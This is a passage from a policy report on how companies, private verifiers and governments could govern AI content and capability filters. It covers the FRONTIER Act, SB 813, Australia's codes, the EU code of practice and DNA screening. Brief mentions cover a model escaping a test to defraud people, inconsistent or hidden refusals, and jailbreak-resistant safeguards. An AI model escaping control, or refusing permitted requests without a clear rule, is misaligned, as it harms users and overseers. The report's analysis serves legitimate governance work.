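| Anthropic | No | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No |
| Google | No | No | Yes |
| Meta | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral AI | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI | No | No | Yes |
| xAI | No hate speech rule | No hate speech rule | No hate speech rule |

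None of the seven providers with a rule stated a legitimate aim for it or clearly exempted users such as journalists. The scoring in the last column is lenient, because providers earned a "yes" mainly for efforts to reduce refusals, which they described outside their usage policies.

The comparison comes from The Future of Free Speech, a think tank that campaigns for free expression, and its scoring reflects that priority. xAI earned the most points for its terms and policies even though it had no hate speech rule. The three conditions test whether a restriction is justified, not whether a missing restriction leaves somebody unprotected, although Article 20 of the same treaty requires states to prohibit incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence.

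Government rules can fail the test too. The Future of Free Speech's *That Violates My Policies* ranks the United States first of six jurisdictions for protecting speech in generative AI, followed by the EU, Brazil, South Korea, India and China. China's national standard is far more detailed than most company policies, so it does fairly well on legality, but enforcing "socialist core values" is not one of the aims the treaty allows.

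#### Testing a capability gate

The same conditions can help assess a filter on cyberattacks. Anthropic's July 2026 policy does quite well on legality because Anthropic publishes the categories, although users could hardly know which vulnerabilities other models could find. Stopping ransomware is clearly a legitimate aim.

Necessity is harder to establish. Sending blocked requests to a weaker model and exempting verified professionals are both less intrusive than refusing. But a wide safety margin restricts many harmless requests, and Anthropic would have to show that a narrower one would not protect people well enough. A block is also hard to call necessary if other models offer the same help. The company's hidden limits on AI research failed the first condition, because users couldn't tell when the model was applying them.

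### Users in other countries

A filter policy written in San Francisco also applies to customers in Nairobi and Berlin. Like Americans, those customers can complain to the company or leave. Each participating country has one vote in ISO, so Kenya's vote counts as much as the United States'. Foreigners can send comments to a US agency, but they can't vote for the Congress that gives the agency its powers. In June 2026, US controls aimed at foreigners cut off British hospitals that had no say in the decision.

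*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* argues that each country should adapt its institutions to local expectations. It suggests asking whether people know where to find the rules and whom to petition for a change. A Brazilian programmer can read Anthropic's cybersecurity policy online, but can petition only Anthropic to change it.

Restrictions can also spread from countries with harsher speech laws. In 2026, the Oversight Board tested ten models from an internet address in Australia and found that they refused more often to criticise governments that restrict speech. Gemini 3 Pro refused to make a protest flyer against the King of Thailand, citing that country's law against insulting the monarchy. Other models' refusals cited a general policy against criticising named leaders, but those models then wrote flyers attacking Donald Trump and King Charles. The Board couldn't determine what caused the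 difference.

Social media companies sometimes comply with a country's speech law by blocking a post only there. AI companies could do the same with content gates, so that Thai law would not limit what Australians can ask for. The Board also wants companies to tell users when a law, a government request or a company policy influenced an answer, and which country is involved.

Separate national rules are less suitable for capability gates, because an attacker could pretend to be in the country with the weakest filter and use the model against a hospital anywhere. This is a strong argument for international rules, which people in five of Lundgren and Tallberg's seven countries preferred. The exceptions were the United States and China, whose companies build most of the leading models.

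## Can the work be divided between companies, private bodies and governments?

A company can draft a filter policy while another body decides whether it is good enough. Lawmakers have divided similar work in several ways, varying who drafts the rules, who approves them, who checks compliance and who punishes failure.

| Arrangement | Who drafts | Who approves | Who checks | Who punishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
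| FRONTIER Act, a US bill (July 2026 text) | Developers write their safety frameworks, and private verifiers design the tests | The Commerce Department sets minimum requirements and licenses the verifiers | A verifier that the developer hires | Courts, when federal or state attorneys general sue |
| Australia's online safety codes | Industry associations | The eSafety Commissioner, the online safety regulator | The Commissioner | Courts, when the Commissioner sues |
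| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Independent experts whom officials appointed | The European Commission and member states | The Commission's AI Office | The Commission, for breaches of the AI Act |
| Screening of DNA orders in the United States | Companies, a standards committee and federal officials, each separately | Nobody approves the whole | Mostly the companies | Nobody, if a company ignores voluntary guidance |

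### Private regulators with a government licence

AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield's proposal for "regulatory markets". Governments would license private regulators and hold them to safety standards, and AI developers would have to buy oversight from one of them. The regulators would compete, so one that found a quicker or more accurate way to test filters could win clients from the others.

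A government might, for example, set the share of harmful biology requests that a filter may miss, and let each private regulator decide how to measure it. That would keep the value judgement with elected officials, whereas a vague goal such as "acceptable risk" would not.

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball proposes letting developers opt in to oversight by a private body that the government has authorised. In exchange, people harmed by a customer's misuse of the model could not sue the developer for damages. He still expects that a developer would be liable if its model escaped from a test and started defrauding people.

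Ball compares AI to electricity and the telephone. A fraud victim can't sue the phone company just because the fraudster used a phone. He also worries that judges and juries with no expertise would otherwise write the first AI safety standards, in whatever order the cases arrived. Lawsuits also compensate people inefficiently. He cites estimates that victims receive about half of the money awarded, compared with 85% under the federal programme for vaccine injuries.

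The telephone comparison is weaker for a company that, unlike a phone company, already reads each request and decides whether to answer it. Ball's bargain would also take away the hospital patient's already difficult claim against the developer, although the patient had no part in the bargain. The Institute for Security and Technology takes the opposite view of liability in its review of a blueprint that also relies on private assessors. It thinks developers should be liable for severe harms, with no blanket exemption, because that liability would give their other duties consequences. It adds that somebody still has to turn that principle into a workable standard.

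### The FRONTIER Act's verifiers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would make private verification compulsory for the largest developers. The July text sets out these steps:

1. The Commerce Department has 180 days to write minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks and rules for independent verification organisations, using notice and comment.
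2. A would-be verifier submits its proposed tests, metrics and procedures. The department licenses it if the plan is adequate and the applicant is independent of the AI industry.
3. Within a year of the first licence, each "very large" developer hires a verifier. These are companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.
4. The verifier reports at least every six months, to the department and the developer at the same time.
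5. The developer has 14 days to explain how it will respond, and the verifier then has seven days to say whether that is enough.
6. The developer publishes the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

The verifier judges whether the developer's safeguards are adequate. In a separate yearly audit, which also applies to somewhat smaller developers, an auditor checks whether the developer followed its own framework. For a biology filter, the auditor might confirm that the developer tests it as often as promised, while the verifier would judge whether it stops enough dangerous requests.

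A developer that withholds records from its verifier, or misleads the department about its response, could be fined up to $1 million a day. The July text lists no fine for rejecting a verifier's recommendation, although the department would write rules on when corrective action is compulsory. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who can suspend the model or restrict particular uses. The Secretary could also make the restriction depend on whether specified safeguards are in place, so an emergency order could make a filter a legal requirement for one model.

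The bill covers only catastrophic risks, with the same casualty and damage thresholds as California's SB 53. Unlike SB 53, it covers help with a cyber weapon even when a person directs the attack. An ordinary ransomware attack on one hospital would still fall below those thresholds, and the bill doesn't cover most content gates.

The bill has an exemption that would directly affect filter policies. It excludes risks from information that people can already find elsewhere, not counting other AI models. A developer could not claim the exemption just on the grounds that its rivals' models give the same answer, which was the reasoning behind Anthropic's July rule on vulnerabilities.

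A more serious flaw is that the bill treats safeguards as adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model offers $100 billion in benefits and $10 billion in expected catastrophic harm, and a better filter costing $1 billion would cut that harm to $2 billion. The model passes without the better filter, even though the filter would prevent $8 billion in expected harm. A verifier should instead ask whether each additional safeguard would prevent more harm than it costs. The department could perhaps require this in its minimum standards for assessments.

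King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the bill for not putting detailed technical standards into law. Industry critics of an earlier draft disliked what one called its "aggressive auditing regime", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Hashim and colleagues report that Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. The details could change again, but developers would still rely on private verifiers.

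### California and Connecticut

California's SB 813 began as a version of Ball's bargain. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) describes the original bill as giving civil immunity for harms caused by an AI model if a private body designated by the state's attorney general had certified the model. AI Frontiers reported that the bill had failed, but legislators rewrote and passed it in August 2026, by 67 votes to 6 in the Assembly and 39 to 0 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*. The governor signed it on 9 September.

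The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and participation is voluntary. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, says the law will establish verification organisations, set requirements for their expertise and independence, and convene working groups to help identify safety standards. The office mentions no immunity from lawsuits in its summary. Without immunity, a developer's main reason to volunteer would be to reassure customers.

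Connecticut offers a smaller legal benefit. Its pilot will run from October 2027 to March 2031, and the state's consumer protection department can approve up to five verifiers. A company that passes verification gets what Fathom calls "evidentiary support" if someone sues it, which would help its defence but not give it full immunity. Fathom campaigned for the pilot, and Ball was a fellow there when he wrote his proposal.

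Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), each would-be verifier has to name the harms it will cover, propose a definition of acceptable risk for each one, and choose the metrics and targets. This is a larger role than Fathom describes, in which the state sets the safety goals and the verifiers work out the technical criteria. The department can reject an application, but its staff will start from the applicant's numbers. Five verifiers could set five different limits on how many dangerous requests a filter may miss.

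Researchers at the University of Connecticut will evaluate the pilot and recommend whether to make it permanent. They may struggle to tell whether verification improves safety, because the companies that volunteer will probably be the ones that expect to pass.

### Who chooses and pays the checker?

AI Frontiers objects that under these schemes developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them. A verifier with a reputation for strictness could lose its clients. The White House accord has a similar gap, as Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out, because it doesn't define who qualifies as an independent auditor. (Desai's company sells AI audits.)

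Fathom, one of the supporters, replies that competing verifiers would improve their methods and that the government could revoke the licence of one whose work proved unreliable. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. The Commerce Department could also order a second assessment at any time to check the first.

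The threat of losing a licence is a weak deterrent when the harm is rare. Suppose a verifier earns $20 million a year from a developer that would leave for a more lenient rival. Leniency raises the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point a year, and a catastrophe would cost the verifier a licence worth $500 million. The expected cost of leniency is $5 million a year, which is less than the $20 million the verifier would lose by being strict. Lawsuits would add little pressure, because the bill makes verifiers immune unless someone was killed or seriously injured and the victim or their family can prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence.

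Second assessments are a better safeguard because they can expose leniency before anyone is hurt. Good evidence for this comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors. In a two-year experiment, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck a sample of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then reduced their emissions.

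The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which mattered most. Measuring smoke is also easier than measuring what a filter misses. But a filter law could copy all of those changes by having the Commerce Department collect a fee from each developer, assign the verifiers itself and repeat some of their tests.

#### Making developers buy insurance

AI Frontiers prefers mandatory liability insurance. The developer would still choose and pay the insurer, but the insurer would lose money if the model caused harm that the insurance covered. It would therefore have reason to test the filter before setting a price, and to charge more if the filter was weak.

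This works best for harms that are frequent enough for an insurer to price and small enough for it to pay. Catastrophic misuse is too rare and too large. Take the earlier example, where a wrongful block costs $5 and a missed request causes $500 of harm on average, so the filter should block anything above about 1%. If much of that average comes from disasters that exceed the insurer's coverage limit, the insurer might have to pay only $100 of it. It would then be content with a threshold of 5/105, or 4.8%, and let through many requests that the public would want blocked. The US nuclear industry deals with large losses by combining private insurance with a pool that all reactor operators pay into after a serious accident, but Congress has also capped the operators' total liability.

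Insurance also depends on liability. If victims can't sue a developer, its insurer has no claims to pay and no reason to inspect the filter. The immunity for misuse that Ball proposes would therefore remove much of the incentive that the AI Frontiers proposal is meant to create.

Insurers might also refuse to sell cover. Ball recalls that in the 1980s, uncertainty about lawsuits left makers of vaccines, aircraft and sports equipment struggling to find affordable insurance, or any insurance at all. If the law required AI developers to be insured, a refusal would amount to a ban on the model, and the insurer would not have to explain its decision to the public. A government could avoid this by acting as insurer of last resort, but it would then have to judge for itself whether the filter was good enough.

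### Australia's codes

Australia lets industry write the first draft. Under the Online Safety Act 2021, the eSafety Commissioner can ask industry associations for a code on harmful content. The associations consult the public and submit a draft. If the Commissioner finds that the draft gives the community appropriate safeguards, she registers it, and it becomes enforceable across the part of the industry it covers. If not, she can write a binding standard herself.

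Commissioner Julie Inman Grant requested the first codes in April 2022. The eight drafts were for different parts of the internet industry and covered the most serious material, such as child sexual abuse and support for terrorism. By June 2023 she had accepted five, for services such as social media and app stores. She rejected the drafts for messaging services and for the broad group that includes websites, apps and online storage, mainly because they didn't commit strongly enough to detecting known images of child abuse.

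The draft for search engines was already out of date because Microsoft and Google had started adding generative AI to their search products, and it didn't deal with what the AI might produce. Inman Grant sent it back instead of rejecting it. The revised code, which she registered in September 2023, requires search companies to reduce the risk that people use these AI features to make synthetic child abuse material.

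Her own standards for the two rejected areas took much longer. She published drafts in November 2023 and final versions in June 2024, which took effect that December, 32 months after the original request. They cover AI services that people could use to generate the most serious material, including "nudify" apps, which create fake naked images from ordinary photographs. Providers have to assess that risk, test their models for it and improve their safeguards. The standards also cover platforms that distribute models for other people to run. Filters on a developer's servers can't reach those models.

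A second set of codes deals with children's access to pornography and other harmful material. Inman Grant requested them in July 2024 and registered the last in September 2025, after asking for stronger commitments, including on AI chatbots. Since March 2026, providers of companion chatbots that can produce sexual, violent or self-harm content have had to keep that content from children, for example by checking users' ages.

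Companies can face penalties of up to A$49.5 million. In 2025 the Commissioner formally warned a British company that ran several popular nudify services, and the company blocked Australian users.

The Commissioner's power to take over gave the associations a reason to improve their drafts. But taking over is slow. Services under the accepted codes had binding duties from December 2023, a year before services under her standards did. A regulator who wants protection soon may therefore accept a mediocre code. A law on AI filters could reduce that temptation by letting the regulator impose a short interim standard on the day it rejects a draft.

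The codes are also a better guide to content gates than to capability gates. Australian law already defined which material was unacceptable, so the companies mostly had to decide how to stop it. An association of AI developers drafting a cybersecurity code would first have to agree on what counts as dangerous help.

#### Would this be legal in the United States?

Congress would have to give a federal agency real control over a filter code drafted by industry. A 2020 law let a private authority write safety and doping rules for horse racing, and the Federal Trade Commission could reject them only if they were inconsistent with the law. A federal appeals court ruled in 2022 that this gave a private body too much power. Congress then let the commission change the rules itself, and another appeals court upheld the revised law. A filter code that an agency could only accept or reject would run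 the same legal risk. The First Amendment would also apply to any code that officials made binding, no matter who drafted it.

### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act puts broad duties on developers of general-purpose models and calls for a code of practice to explain how to meet them. The European Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs to draft the code, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and invited other people to comment. Nearly 1,000 took part, from AI companies, universities, copyright holders and campaign groups. The chairs read the comments and decided what to write, without putting it to a vote.

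Work on the code began on 30 September 2024. The chairs published three drafts, in November, December and March, and the final code on 10 July 2025. This was ten weeks after the legal deadline, but the process took just over nine months, far quicker than the harmonised standards for high-risk AI. A small group with the power to decide can work faster than a committee that needs consensus. Everyone also had a reason to finish because the AI Act's duties were due to apply from 2 August 2025.

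The most noticeable change between drafts was in which risks developers had to assess. Early drafts included large-scale discrimination, but the third moved it to a list of additional risks that developers could consider. The final code requires every developer of the most capable models to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation. This choice largely favoured capability gates. Civil society groups objected to the narrower list, while several large companies still thought the code went too far.

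The code requires developers to use safeguards that hold up against attempts to get around them, including jailbreaks. Its examples include filtering inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse, and releasing it in stages. The company chooses among these, sets its own risk tiers and decides when the remaining risk is acceptable. It then has to explain that decision to the AI Office in a report on each model.

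Developers normally have to bring in outside evaluators as well, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or they have looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception is understandable in a young field, but it gives companies little reason to help the field grow.

The Commission and the member states approved the code on 1 August 2025. Signing was voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. The Act still applies to Meta, which must show compliance by other means. Signing does not create a legal presumption that a company complies with the Act, but the Commission has said it will focus its supervision of signatories on whether they follow the code.

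Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that let its filter policy drift could therefore be fined if its reports no longer supported its claim that the risk was acceptable. The AI Office would need enough technical staff to notice the discrepancy. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the code doesn't require outside evaluators to be licensed, so the office also has to judge how good they were.

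Under the EU's approach, the public has a say in which dangers matter for a filter policy, and officials can see the company's reasoning. The company still decides the threshold, the boundary cases and the exemptions. Two signatories could set very different cybersecurity thresholds and both comply, if each justified its choice well.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Companies that make DNA to order have had to control access to a capability that can be misused for much longer than AI developers have. A customer sends in a genetic sequence and receives the physical DNA, which might help a vaccine researcher or someone trying to build a dangerous virus. As with a biology filter, the company has to decide whether to fill the order based only on the request and whatever it can find out about the customer.

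The industry acted first. In 2009 several leading companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed to compare every order with a shared database of dangerous sequences, check who the customer was and keep records. Its members account for roughly 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. The agreement stopped members from winning customers from each other by skipping checks entirely, but it didn't bind the companies that hold the remaining 20%.

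In 2010 the US government issued voluntary guidance for companies that make DNA to order. It set a common minimum, including a recommendation to check stretches of 200 DNA letters, and listed the officials to contact about a suspicious order. By the time the government revised it in 2023, customers could assemble long sequences from short pieces and buy machines to print DNA in their own laboratories. The revision covered makers of these machines and recommended that, from October 2026, companies check stretches as short as 50 letters.

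ISO published an international standard, ISO 20688-2, in 2024, 15 years after the companies' protocol. It deals mainly with the quality of synthetic genes but includes requirements for biosecurity screening. Sellers don't have to adopt the standard, but a buyer in any country can require it in a contract, and an auditor can check that the seller meets it.

The White House tried to supply that force through research funding. A framework from April 2024 would have required federally funded scientists to buy only from companies that screened their orders. In May 2025, just as the requirement was starting, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. They missed the deadline, which left companies unsure what the government expected. Spending conditions are quicker to introduce than regulations but easier for a new administration to withdraw. These conditions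 also wouldn't have stopped privately funded buyers from using companies that didn't screen.

In an experiment published in 2024, outside researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested how well the layers worked together. With the FBI's knowledge, they ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 shipped them. The companies broke no law. Each layer had described how to screen orders, but none had required a test of whether the screening caught a determined buyer. A filter law that required developers to adopt a policy but not to measure their miss rates would leave the same gap.

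A later case went better. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that screening software often failed to recognise the DNA that encodes them. The team told the software's developers before publishing, and most updated their products. The updated software caught about 97% of the redesigned sequences judged most likely to work. The researchers published their method but gave the riskiest data to an independent organisation that vets anyone who requests it. No government ordered any of this, and no rule required DNA sellers to install the update.
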